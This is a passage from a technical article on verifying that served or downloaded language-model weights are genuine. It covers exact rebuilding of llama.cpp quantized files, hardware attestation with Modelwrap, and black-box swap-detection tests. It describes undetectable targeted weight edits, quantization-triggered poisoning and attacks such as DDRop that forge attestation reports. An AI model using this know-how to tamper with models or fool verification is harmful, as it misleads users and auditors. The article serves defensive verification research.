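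Without a record, a verifier who gets different bytes can't tell whether the quantizer cheated or the guess was wrong. Of the 198 files, 154 use formats in which the environment probably affects the weights. Liu and Tsai have not shown that it does for the other 44.

### How a compiler setting changes the weights

Quantization is repeatable on a single machine. Liu and Tsai ran 16 combinations of machine, program build and format ten times each, and each combination gave the same file every time. But when they quantized the same weights with the same llama.cpp release on an Apple M4 and on a Linux PC with an x86 processor, the files matched only in the 8-bit format, Q8_0, and differed in the other three formats.

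The cause is rounding. A processor can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* by multiplying, rounding the product, adding, and rounding again. Many processors can also multiply and add in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds only at the end. The compiler determines which method the program uses, and the two sometimes give slightly different results.

A difference this small can change which scale has the smallest error for a block. For a block of two weights, 1.00 and 0.642, the program might be choosing between the scales 0.147 and 0.140. It finds each weight's error by multiplying the scale by the code and subtracting the product from the weight. With a scale of 0.147, the code for 1.00 is 7 and the product is 1.029.

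Suppose also that the processor rounds products to three digits, and that everything else is exact. Without fusing, 1.029 becomes 1.03 and the error is −0.030. With fusing, the error is −0.029. The program then squares the errors and adds them up:

| | Scale 0.147 | Scale 0.140 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored codes | 7 and 4 | 7 and 5 |
| Restored weights | 1.029 and 0.588 | 0.980 and 0.700 |
| Total squared error without fusing | 0.003816 | 0.003764 |
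| Total squared error with fusing | 0.003757 | 0.003764 |

The program picks 0.140 and stores 7 and 5 without fusing, but picks 0.147 and stores 7 and 4 with fusing. The second weight therefore becomes 0.700 in one file and 0.588 in the other, although both quantizers worked correctly.

Real processors keep about seven digits in this kind of calculation, so close calls in rounding are much rarer. In the 4-bit copy of the 1.5-billion-weight model, fusing changed 0.22% of the weights, most of them only slightly, but that is still enough to make the digests differ. The share of bytes that differed grew with model size across the three sizes Liu and Tsai tested, up to 14 billion weights.

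The compiler option `-ffp-contract=off` turns off fusing. With it, all four formats came out identical on the two machines. Perplexity on a standard text rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Liu and Tsai measured perplexity for one model in one format, so the effect could be larger elsewhere, but there is no obvious reason to expect that.

Other software has had the same problem. According to *-ffp-contract=fast* (2021), code compiled with GCC can give different results after an unrelated change, because the change may affect which operations the compiler fuses. Developers of a speech codec turned fusing off after Apple's compiler began using it by default in version 14 (3GPP, *Resolve #883 "Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour"*). A verifier therefore needs the compiler's version and settings as well as its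 name.

In July 2026 the developer theadamdanielsson proposed making `-ffp-contract=off` the default for llama.cpp's quantization code. The proposal, pull request 25353, was still open in September. The same developer maintains ggufpacker, a tool that packages everything needed to rebuild a quantized file and publishes statements that different machines produced the same bytes. The tool works for files made with `-ffp-contract=off`. For older files, it can rebuild Q8_0 exactly, but most lower-bit formats need a correction afterwards, and ggufpacker can't publish matching-bytes statements for those.

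### Rebuilding eight published files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files that people download. They chose the Q4_K_M and Q8_0 files from four repositories by bartowski. Each repository includes the full-precision GGUF file and the importance matrix, and its model card lists the llama.cpp release. They compared the weights tensor by tensor instead of hashing whole files, because llama.cpp writes the path to the importance matrix on the quantizer's disk into the file's metadata.

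Only one of the eight files, the 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B, could be rebuilt from the information on the model cards alone. The cards for most of the others lacked two necessary details.

The first was the recipe, meaning the format used for each tensor. For the Qwen3.5 models, bartowski had departed from the Q4_K_M preset, keeping some tensors at 32 bits and storing others in 5-, 6- or 8-bit formats. On x86, the standard preset reproduced 341 of the 441 tensors in Qwen3.5-4B, and the actual recipe reproduced all of them. A verifier can get the recipe without asking the quantizer, because the header of the published file lists the format of every tensor. Liu and Tsai also used this method to rebuild all 23 versions of the smallest Qwen3.5 model, none of which they had been able to rebuild from the preset name alone.

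The other missing detail was whether the compiler had fused operations. On the x86 machine this made no difference, because the default build of the quantization code doesn't use the fused instruction there. On the Apple machine, which has an Arm processor, the researchers had to turn fusing off to match the 4-bit files.

With both details supplied, they rebuilt seven of the eight files exactly on x86 and five on Arm:

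| Model | Q4_K_M, x86 | Q4_K_M, Arm | Q8_0, x86 | Q8_0, Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | exact | exact | exact | one tensor differs |
| Qwen3.5-2B | exact | exact | exact | one tensor differs |
| Qwen3.5-4B | exact | exact | exact | exact |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no match | no match | exact | exact |

The single tensors that differ on Arm contain all-zero blocks. The two kinds of processor store different codes for these blocks, but both sets of codes decode to zero, so the models are numerically the same. The digest still changes, so a verifier needs to know the processor type or adjust for these blocks.

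The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B is a more serious failure. It was made with an older llama.cpp release that compiles the quantization code for the processor of the machine it is built on, and nobody recorded which processor bartowski used. The researchers tried six configurations, and the best matched only 170 of 339 tensors. Four good-faith rebuilds of the 1.5-billion-weight model, which came from the same release, gave three different results, none of which matched the published file.

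Compiling for the exact processor also makes it harder to check llama.cpp's own program files. In January 2025 its developers accepted *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* (bmwiedemann, 2025), a change that avoids compiling for the exact processor when the person compiling asks for a reproducible build. By the release that bartowski used for the Qwen3.5 models, the quantization code no longer depended on the exact processor by default. New quantized files should therefore be easier to rebuild exactly than old ones.

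The release number still matters because a preset can change between releases. llama.cpp's *llama-quant : correct `n_attention_wv` usage* fixed a mistake in how the program chose each tensor's format. The developer who introduced the mistake had seen no difference in any test, and bartowski noticed it.

These results come from a single quantizer, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Liu and Tsai got the same outcome with a Granite model from IBM, but bartowski had quantized that one too. Unsloth has its own calibration data and its own method for choosing which layers get more bits. It publishes its importance matrix for Qwen3.8-27B, which would help a verifier, but the trial included none of Unsloth's files.

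### Calibration data that nobody could recompute

In the trial, Liu and Tsai used the importance matrices bartowski had published. They also tried to recompute the one for the smallest Qwen3.5 model by running the model over the sample text linked from its card, using the same llama.cpp release.

The new matrix had the same structure, with 186 entries and the right number of tokens for each, but the importance values in every entry were slightly off, typically by about 0.0055%. The Arm and x86 processors also produced different values from each other, and turning off fusing on Arm had no effect. The program calculates these values by running the model and adding up a very large number of results, so small rounding differences can accumulate. bartowski presumably did the calculation on other hardware, perhaps a graphics card.

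Even differences this small changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the finished model when the researchers quantized it with their own matrix instead of the published one. A verifier therefore has to get the exact matrix from the quantizer, and the record should include the matrix's digest.

A dishonest quantizer could still choose or alter the matrix to damage the model in a particular way. Anyone who repeated the quantization with that matrix would get the same harmful file and report a match. The digest shows which matrix the quantizer used, but someone would have to judge whether it was a reasonable choice.

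### When the files don't match exactly

A verifier who can't recreate the environment may want to accept a file that nearly matches the rebuilt one. Honest differences are mostly very small. Changing a stored 4-bit code moves a weight by at least one full step, typically about 20 times as far as fusing does. Liu and Tsai found that a statistical test could usually distinguish cheating from honest differences if the quantizer changed enough weights at random.

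However, the test has to accept whatever an honest quantizer might have produced. A verifier who doesn't know the environment has to allow for several, and random changes to just under 0.2% of the weights can then pass as normal variation. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, that is about two million of the roughly 1.1 billion weights in the main 4-bit format. If the verifier knows the environment but can't reproduce it, about 200,000 changes can pass.

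Liu and Tsai made targeted edits that stayed below the limits of all their statistical tests, and in two of three attempts the model's next word changed as intended. One altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". These demonstrations were harmless and limited to single words, but they show that a quantizer can deliberately change a model's answers and still produce a file that passes a similarity test.

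The same objection applies to the rounding errors in Sharif's proposed records, since a targeted edit could stay within the allowed error. An exact comparison doesn't have this weakness.

### Checking only some of the blocks

Rebuilding a large model takes time, so a verifier might prefer to rebuild a random sample of it. The most common GGUF formats group weights into blocks of 256, so a model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. The quantizer could commit to all of them with a tree of hashes, like the one in Sigstore's log, and the verifier could then ask for particular blocks and rebuild those.

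If the quantizer has altered *m* of *N* blocks and the verifier checks *k* chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one altered block is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*) ≥ 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* blocks from *n*. The fraction is the probability that the whole sample misses the altered blocks.

Suppose that 100 blocks are altered and the verifier wants a 95% chance of finding one. It is enough to make e^(−*km*/*N*) equal to 0.05, which gives

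*k* = (*N*/*m*) × ln 20 ≈ 270,000 × 3.0 ≈ 810,000.

These 810,000 blocks are only 3% of the total, but checking them still takes a lot of data. To prove that a block belongs to the tree, the quantizer has to send about 25 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 800 bytes. That comes to about 650 megabytes for all the blocks checked, although proofs that share hashes would be a few times smaller. The verifier also needs the source weights for each block. If the publisher signed a single digest for the whole weight file, the verifier has to download all 14 gigabytes to authenticate them.

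Sampling also works worst against the smallest changes. By the same formula, a verifier would need about 8.1 million checks if ten blocks were altered, and would have to check 95% of the model if only one was. Liu and Tsai conclude that a full rebuild makes more sense whenever the rebuild can be exact.

### A signed record and independent rebuilders

Someone who has downloaded the full weights and quantized them correctly already has a trustworthy file and doesn't need the quantizer's copy. Rebuilding is therefore most useful if a few people do it on behalf of everyone else. Liu and Tsai propose the following arrangement:

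1. The quantizer signs a manifest with the digest of the source weights, the recipe for every tensor, the digest of the importance matrix, the metadata and the build environment.
2. Independent rebuilders repeat the quantization from these inputs.
3. They sign their results, whether or not the files match, and publish them in an append-only log.
4. Users look up the file's digest in the log before they run it.

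If everyone who follows the manifest should get the same bytes, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false claim. Having several rebuilders protects against mistakes and makes it harder for a quantizer to bribe them for a favorable result. Users still have to decide which rebuilders to trust, but anyone who repeats the work can check those rebuilders' results.

Most of the necessary parts already exist. SLSA records have general fields that could hold the importance matrix and the build settings, but the specification doesn't require quantizers to fill them in. The program digest in Sharif's records identifies the quantization program but doesn't help someone on a different kind of computer build an equivalent one. With fusing off by default, the environment part of the manifest could list only the llama.cpp release, one compiler setting and, because of the blocks of zeros, the processor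 type.

Even a perfect match shows only that the quantizer was honest about this step. The file may still work badly, and *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can prepare source weights that become harmful only after an honest quantization.

Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp's quantization, which runs on the main processor. Other popular methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run on graphics cards, where exact rebuilding may not be possible. For files made with those methods, Liu and Tsai suggest hardware attestation of the quantization program and its inputs.

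## Can hardware attestation show which weights a server loaded?

A rebuild can connect a quantized file to its publisher's weights, but the company's endpoint may be running a different file. The operator controls everything the server reports about itself, including the digest. Remote attestation relies instead on a signing key that the operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor's maker, usually Intel or AMD, builds a secret for this key into the chip, and the chip signs a statement about the software it started.

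An ordinary hardware attestation doesn't cover the model weights, because the server reads them from disk after the hardware takes its measurements. Software can extend the attestation to cover them. The harder problems are that researchers have repeatedly forged attestations and that most machines people use to run local models can't produce them.

### A signed report on what started

Cloud servers usually run many virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read their memory. With Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never has, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine, and it is the most common kind of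 enclave on servers.

As the enclave starts, the processor hashes its initial code and settings to produce a launch measurement. A client can then check the server like this:

1. The client sends a fresh random number.
2. The enclave gives the processor this number and a digest of the public key it uses for encrypted connections.
3. The processor adds the launch measurement and signs the whole report.
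4. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, the number against the one it sent, and the measurement against the value it expects.
5. The client opens an encrypted connection and checks that the server holds the private key that matches the one in the report.

Without the random number, the operator could present a report made before the software changed. Without the last step, the operator could show a genuine report from one machine and answer requests on another.

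The client also needs to know what measurement to expect. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, lists an open-source program that calculates the expected measurement from the software. Tinfoil, a company that sells access to models running in enclaves, publishes its software and settings on GitHub. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*, an automated process on GitHub calculates the expected measurements and records them in Sigstore's public log. Outsiders can rebuild the system image byte for byte and compare the results.

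Tinfoil's client can accept a cached attestation report, so it relies on the connection key for freshness. The enclave creates the private key itself and never releases it, which makes an old report useless to anyone who doesn't control that enclave.

Tying the attestation report to the connection is difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing it. With all seven, an attacker could let a client verify a genuine server and then divert the client's data to a compromised one. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol's focus on which software a server runs rather than on where the server is.

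### The weights come later

The processor finishes the launch measurement before vLLM reads a model from disk. Two servers with the same software could therefore produce identical measurements even if one loaded Qwen's weights and the other a doctored copy.

The measured software could check the publisher's signature before loading the model. But the operator controls the disk, and a malicious hypervisor could supply the approved bytes for the signature check and then different bytes when vLLM reads the file. Including the weights in the system image would avoid this, but the operator would then need a separate large image for every model.

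Tinfoil (2026) describes another solution, called Modelwrap, which checks the data every time the server reads it:

1. The operator chooses a Hugging Face repository and an exact commit. Modelwrap downloads the files and compares them with Hugging Face's checksums.
2. Modelwrap packs the files into a read-only disk image.
3. It divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and builds a tree of hashes over them, like the one in Sigstore's log. Such a tree is called a Merkle tree, and it ends in a single root digest.
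4. Tinfoil writes the root into a configuration file and puts that file's digest in the kernel command line, a list of settings that the operating system receives at start-up. The processor includes the command line in the launch measurement.
5. When vLLM reads a block, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes it and checks the result against the tree. If the block is wrong, the read fails and vLLM never receives the data.

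The processor measures the root hash and the code that enforces it, not the weights themselves. An enclave with the expected measurement therefore can't read data from the model disk that doesn't match that hash. vLLM needs no changes because the operating system does the check. Android phones have used dm-verity in a similar way since 2013 to protect their system files.

### From 140 gigabytes to 32 bytes

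Tinfoil gives the example of a 140-gigabyte model. The number of blocks is

140,000,000,000 / 4,096 ≈ 34.2 million.

Each block has a SHA-256 digest of 32 bytes, and 128 of these digests fit in one new block. dm-verity hashes the new blocks in turn:

| Layer | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Model data | 34,179,688 |
| Digests of the data | 267,029 |
| Digests of the layer above | 2,087 |
| Digests of the layer above | 17 |
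| Digests of the layer above | 1 |

The digest of the last block is the root, which is 32 bytes long. The kernel needs at most four blocks of digests to check one block, so it doesn't have to reread the whole model.

The tree adds about 0.79% to the size of the data, or 1.1 gigabytes in the example. Storing 32 bytes for every 4,096 bytes of data accounts for 0.78%, and the smaller layers add the rest. Tinfoil measured a similar 0.8% for real models.

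In Tinfoil's own tests on fast solid-state drives, the check made reading a model that wasn't already in memory take about 80% longer. Once the model is in the graphics card's memory, the server no longer reads it from disk, so it answers at full speed. Building the image, which is done once, took 5 seconds for a 549-megabyte Gemma model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2.

### What a matching root leaves open

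Anyone can run Modelwrap on the same public commit and compare the resulting root with the one in Tinfoil's configuration. This works only if the packing is repeatable, and different tool versions could produce different images. According to Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026), Modelwrap therefore runs exact versions of its tools in a container identified by digest. It also mixes a value derived from the repository's name and commit into the hashes, so the same weights uploaded under another name give a different root.

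For a private model, outsiders can't recalculate the root without the weights. They can still see whether it has changed.

The root covers every file in the image, so it protects the chat template and tokenizer as well as the weights. The configuration file also lists the containers that hold the server program. If the operator replaced vLLM with a version that adds instructions to every prompt, the measurement would change. Ordinary file signing can't guarantee that.

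Tinfoil's customers normally verify only a router, which runs in its own enclave and checks the model servers on their behalf. The router's code fixes which GitHub repository belongs to each model name, but the router accepts that repository's latest release. Tinfoil could therefore publish a release with different weights under the same name, and customers' programs would accept it. The change would appear in the public log, but a customer who needs a particular model would have to compare the served model's root with an approved one. The router publishes the release and measurement it currently accepts for each model.

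Attestation at start-up also doesn't detect changes made to a running program. If an outsider exploited a flaw in vLLM to run code inside the enclave, they could alter the weights in memory. dm-verity checks only disk reads, and a new attestation report would still contain the original measurement.

### Extending the protection to the graphics card

Large models usually run on a graphics card (GPU), which has its own memory. The weights leave the processor's encrypted memory when the server sends them to the card, and without further protection, the operator could read or change them on the way.

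NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode extends the enclave to its Hopper and Blackwell data center GPUs. It encrypts the link between the CPU and the GPU, as well as the links between GPUs in machines with several. The GPU also signs its own attestation report. The H100, a Hopper GPU, does not encrypt the weights in its memory. NVIDIA relies on the hardware to block outside access and on the memory being hard to tap because it is in the same package as the GPU.

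Tinfoil's enclave checks each GPU's report during start-up and doesn't start if the check fails. The client relies on the processor's report, which covers the code that made the check, rather than checking the GPU's report directly. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large generative models, likewise treats a GPU as untrusted until the enclave has checked its report.

This arrangement adds hardware and software that the client has to trust. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, notes that the confidential virtual machine has full control over the GPU's configuration. A flaw in the virtual machine can therefore put the GPU at risk.

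The cost in speed is moderate. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) served a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights through vLLM on one H100, with and without the protection:

| Measurement | Simultaneous requests | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
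| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

The busy server lost about 3% of its output, while with a single user the loss was about 15%. Cai and colleagues call this kind of hardware the most robust defense against a provider secretly swapping models, but note that the client must then trust the chip maker instead of the provider.

### Attacks that need access to the machine

In 2025, researchers showed that they could extract the keys used for some attestation reports by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on the DDR5 memory of current servers. The memory encryption always turned the same data into the same encrypted text. By recording the encrypted values and matching them with known data, the team could reconstruct private keys, according to Cybersecurity Help's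 *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that the keys obtained included one that certifies Intel's attestation keys. An operator with this key could sign a false report for a server running outside any enclave. In a design like Tinfoil's, such a report would also undermine the GPU check, because the client learns of that check only through the processor's report.

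A newer attack can falsify an attestation report without stealing a key. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built an interposer from $159 worth of parts that drops selected writes to memory. The processor then reads old data as current, because the encryption doesn't show whether data is up to date. On Intel TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report with the false measurement.

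An operator could use the DDRop attack to serve any model while presenting the measurement of the approved root. They would need to control the server's software and make one brief visit to install the board. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first active attack of this kind to work on DDR5. An earlier one, Battering RAM, used a module costing less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, but worked only on older DDR4 memory.

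The makers do not promise protection against these physical attacks. AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail because it considers physical attacks out of scope (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel also considers them out of scope (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). According to Cybersecurity Help, NVIDIA acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement. In its response to the earlier DDR4 attacks, Intel (2025) advised clients to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected, and added that owners can identify their machines through certificates during attestation.

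That limit may be acceptable to someone who rents a server in a well-guarded data center. It is more serious when the client doesn't trust the operator, who keeps the server in their own office. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying an enclave's report to a particular machine in a known data center, which would help a cloud customer but not a client of an office server.

### Attacks that need only software

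Intel and AMD intend enclaves to be protected even from the machine's own administrator, so an attack that needs only control of the machine's software defeats that protection. *Fabricked* (2026) demonstrates such an attack against AMD SEV-SNP. Firmware under the attacker's control misdirects memory traffic while the processor sets up a table that protects the enclave's memory. The damaged table then fails to block the hypervisor, which can forge attestation reports.

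*Mior* (2026) achieves the same result by sending the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The setup appears to have succeeded, but the protections are not in place.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's older EPYC Milan chips that extracts the secret seed from which each chip derives its attestation keys. The signing key depends on this seed and the firmware version. Clients normally reject reports from firmware with known flaws, but an attacker with the seed can calculate the key for a newer version and sign a report that appears to come from a fully updated chip.

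Other attacks expose data without forging a report. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover data from AMD's enclaves through traces left in the processor's cache, a flaw AMD numbered CVE-2026-40671. TDXRay lets a malicious host infer data from an Intel enclave's pattern of memory use. Intel maintains in *TDXRay* (2026) that programs can prevent this by following its security guidance, while AMD, in a document of the same title, classifies the techniques as known and out of scope. These leaks threaten the privacy of prompts more than the identity of the model, unless an attacker uses them to obtain a signing key.

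Despite these attacks, a valid report is much better evidence than a digest that the server supplies, because a dishonest operator would have to compromise the machine's firmware or memory to fake one. But the attack hardware is cheap and the DDRop team is publishing its designs and code, so attackers other than governments may be able to do this.

### Which local machines have the hardware?

Intel offers TDX on Xeon server processors, and AMD offers SEV-SNP on EPYC server processors. GPU protection requires a suitable NVIDIA card, such as an H100. Chuang and colleagues describe a broader shift from enclaves on PC-oriented hardware to confidential virtual machines on servers. A recent server may have the required hardware, but a laptop or gaming PC running Ollama almost certainly doesn't.

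Many PCs do have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component that can store measurements and sign them. Windows 11 requires one, while Macs don't have one. With measured boot, each program in the start-up sequence hashes the next one before running it and sends the digest to the TPM. The TPM combines it with the value already in a register:

new value = H(old value, digest of the next program)

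Software can add to this value but can't set it to a chosen number, and only a restart clears it. Replacing the operating system's kernel changes every later value. A client can send a random number and receive the final value signed together with that number, much as it would with an enclave.

Linux can keep measuring files after start-up, including a GGUF file when the server opens it. An IT department could use this to find out whether an office computer had opened an unapproved model. The department would need a list of the expected digests of all the files it chose to measure, and would have to revise the list whenever software updates changed those files.

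A TPM doesn't encrypt or isolate the server's memory, so an administrator can let the computer measure the approved program and file, then alter the running program without changing the recorded values. The signed values also don't show which program answered a request. TPM measurements help an owner detect an intruder's changes to the files, but they are weak evidence of what the server is running when its operator controls the whole machine.

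### Apple's published software images

Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or Mac, runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the software image for each production version and records the image's measurements in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts each request only for servers whose attested software is in that log.

Researchers can download the images and run them in a virtual environment on a Mac. They can confirm that an image matches its listed measurement without the full source code, but a hidden function is much harder to find in compiled software than in source code. To run a secret version for one user, Apple would have to defeat its own hardware protections or add the version to the log, where others could find it.

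Users still have to trust Apple for the chips, the servers and the device that checks them. They also can't choose to run a particular public commit of Qwen3.5-4B there, which they could do with Modelwrap. But the device checks the servers automatically and sends nothing if the check fails. An ordinary Ollama or vLLM client sends the prompt to whatever server answers at the configured address.

### Attesting the quantization step

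Attestation can also help with files that nobody can rebuild exactly, such as those quantized on graphics cards. In an attestable build, the quantizer runs the conversion inside an enclave. The measured program hashes the source weights, the recipe and any calibration data, then makes the quantized file and hashes that too. The processor then signs a report containing these hashes.

A user can check the attestation report in seconds without repeating the conversion, so rounding differences between machines don't matter. The enclave has to run the whole conversion, including any GPU work, because only signing digests supplied from outside would prove nothing about how the file was made.

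A drawback of attestation is that the result depends on the security of one machine at one moment. Anyone can repeat a rebuild years later, but someone who can forge a single report can distribute a harmful file with it indefinitely. Quantizers could limit the damage by recording each report in a public log when they make the file. If researchers later broke that type of chip, users could tell which reports were older than the known attack, though an unknown attacker might have found the flaw earlier.

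A user who wanted to connect the publisher's weights to a running server would need both kinds of report. The quantization report would link the signed weights to the digest of the 4-bit file, and the server's report would link the running enclave to a Modelwrap root. The user would then have to confirm that the file in the image with that root has the digest given in the quantization report.

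## Can a model swap be detected from the answers alone?

Most machines that run local models can't produce a hardware attestation, so a client who doubts the operator may have only the answers to check. Several tests use little else, and a few hundred requests are usually enough for them to detect an unrelated model that answers every request. They are much worse at detecting a quantized copy of the right model, or a substitute that answers only some of the requests.

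### Two samples of text

A model server normally picks each token partly by chance, so the right model can answer the same prompt in many ways. One odd answer therefore proves little. The client has to collect many answers and test whether they come from the same probability distribution as the expected model's.

A client that has a reference copy, meaning a copy of the model that it trusts and can run, can send the same prompts to the copy and the endpoint and compare the answers. Without a reference copy, the client can compare the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. That can reveal a change, but if the endpoint served the wrong model from the start, the two sets of answers will match.

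A test's power is the probability that it detects a swap when one has happened. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it flags a server that is running the advertised model. Researchers often set the false alarm rate at 5%, in which case a test with 5% power is no better than chance.

### Questions with telling answers

A model's answer about its own name is too vague to help detect a swap, even if the operator hasn't dictated it. Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave their family and developer, but were right about their size or quantization less than 5% of the time.

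A client can run a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and compare the score with the published one. This can expose a much weaker model but may not reveal a compressed copy of the right one. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the general knowledge benchmark MMLU, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. The 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B did very slightly better than the original. A dishonest operator can also recognize published questions and send only those to the right model.

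Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, offers a more specialized benchmark, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. It compares tool calls from other companies' deployments of Kimi with those from Moonshot's own service. A poor result shows that a deployment works badly, whatever the reason, but a good result doesn't show which weights it is running.

LLMmap, a tool by Pasquini and colleagues, asks questions that different models answer differently. It turns the answers into a list of numbers and names the model in its database whose stored list is closest. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), LLMmap's makers wanted questions whose answers wouldn't be affected by small changes to a model. The tool is therefore suited to telling Qwen from Llama, but not a 4-bit Qwen from the original.

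### Eleven failed matches out of 24

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used LLMmap on services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, and tested eight models at each of three sellers between September and December 2025. At 11 of these 24 endpoints, LLMmap identified a different model from the one advertised. Three more endpoints matched the advertised model, but their LLMmap distance was more than 1.25 times that of the official service.

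The researchers also tested LLMmap on servers they had set up themselves, where it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so false alarms can't explain 11 failures. However, the test covered only three advertised models.

A failed match is weaker evidence of which model was substituted. At two sellers, LLMmap identified "GPT-5" as GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion weights. But the endpoints were at distances of 20.9 and 23.5 from the GLM-4-9B entry, while the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own, so neither was a close match. Both endpoints also scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, which would be surprising for such a small model. The actual substitute may have been missing from the database.

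Some of the failures don't look like cost-cutting, because the model matched a larger and more expensive one. One seller's GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, and another's GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o.

A match does not show that the service is sound. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three sellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% through Google's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the sellers ran the right model with its reasoning reduced or turned off.

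### Comparing whole answers

A more general approach is to compare all the text and not just the answers to special questions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the method on which most later work builds. The client sends each prompt several times to the endpoint and to the reference copy. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes

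average similarity of two reference answers + average similarity of two endpoint answers − 2 × average similarity of a reference answer and an endpoint answer.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much the endpoint's answers differ from the reference copy's. Suppose both are asked to describe a fruit. The reference copy answers "a red apple" and "a ripe apple", and the endpoint answers "the green pear" and "the green plum". If each word is one token, the two answers within each pair share two tokens, and answers from different pairs share none. The MMD here is the sum of the two within-pair counts minus twice the average count between pairs, or 2 + 2 − 0 = 4. If the endpoint had answered "a red apple" and "a green apple", answers from different pairs would share 2.25 tokens on average, and the MMD would be 2 + 2 − 4.5 = −0.5. With so few answers, chance can push the MMD slightly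 below zero.

To judge whether a value is large, the program can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recompute the MMD each time. If the real grouping gives a larger value than 95% of the shuffles, the test flags the endpoint.

Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. It almost always detected a completely different model. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and flagged 11 whose answers differed from those of Meta's weights, some by as much as an entirely different model's would.

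### Ranking one answer among a hundred

An operator might notice a client that sends the same prompt ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the endpoint only once and use ordinary user questions. They sample repeatedly only from the reference copy, generating 100 answers to each prompt.

The reference copy also scores every answer. At each position, it ranks all possible next tokens by probability, with the most likely ranked 1. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. The test then calculates the fraction of the 100 local answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random.

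If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones, so over many prompts the fractions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. For *n* prompts, with the fractions sorted as *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the test measures the departure from an even spread as

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)².

For four prompts, the ideal fractions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Observed fractions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² ≈ 0.02. Fractions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give ω² ≈ 0.61, because all four answers are unusual for the reference copy.

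### Quantized copies often pass

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests on quantized copies, allowing 100 requests to the endpoint for each. They varied the share of answers that came from the copy from none to all, and averaged the power over that range:

| Model | 4-bit copy, rank test | 4-bit copy, MMD | 8-bit copy, rank test | 8-bit copy, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 39.2% | 21.4% | 4.9% | 4.3% |
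| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 62.5% | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.6% | 50.0% | 4.9% | 9.0% |

For Gemma and Mistral, the 8-bit results are close to the 5% expected by chance. Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers on 10,000 outputs from each model to tell 8-bit copies from the originals. The classifiers were right about half the time, as expected from guessing.

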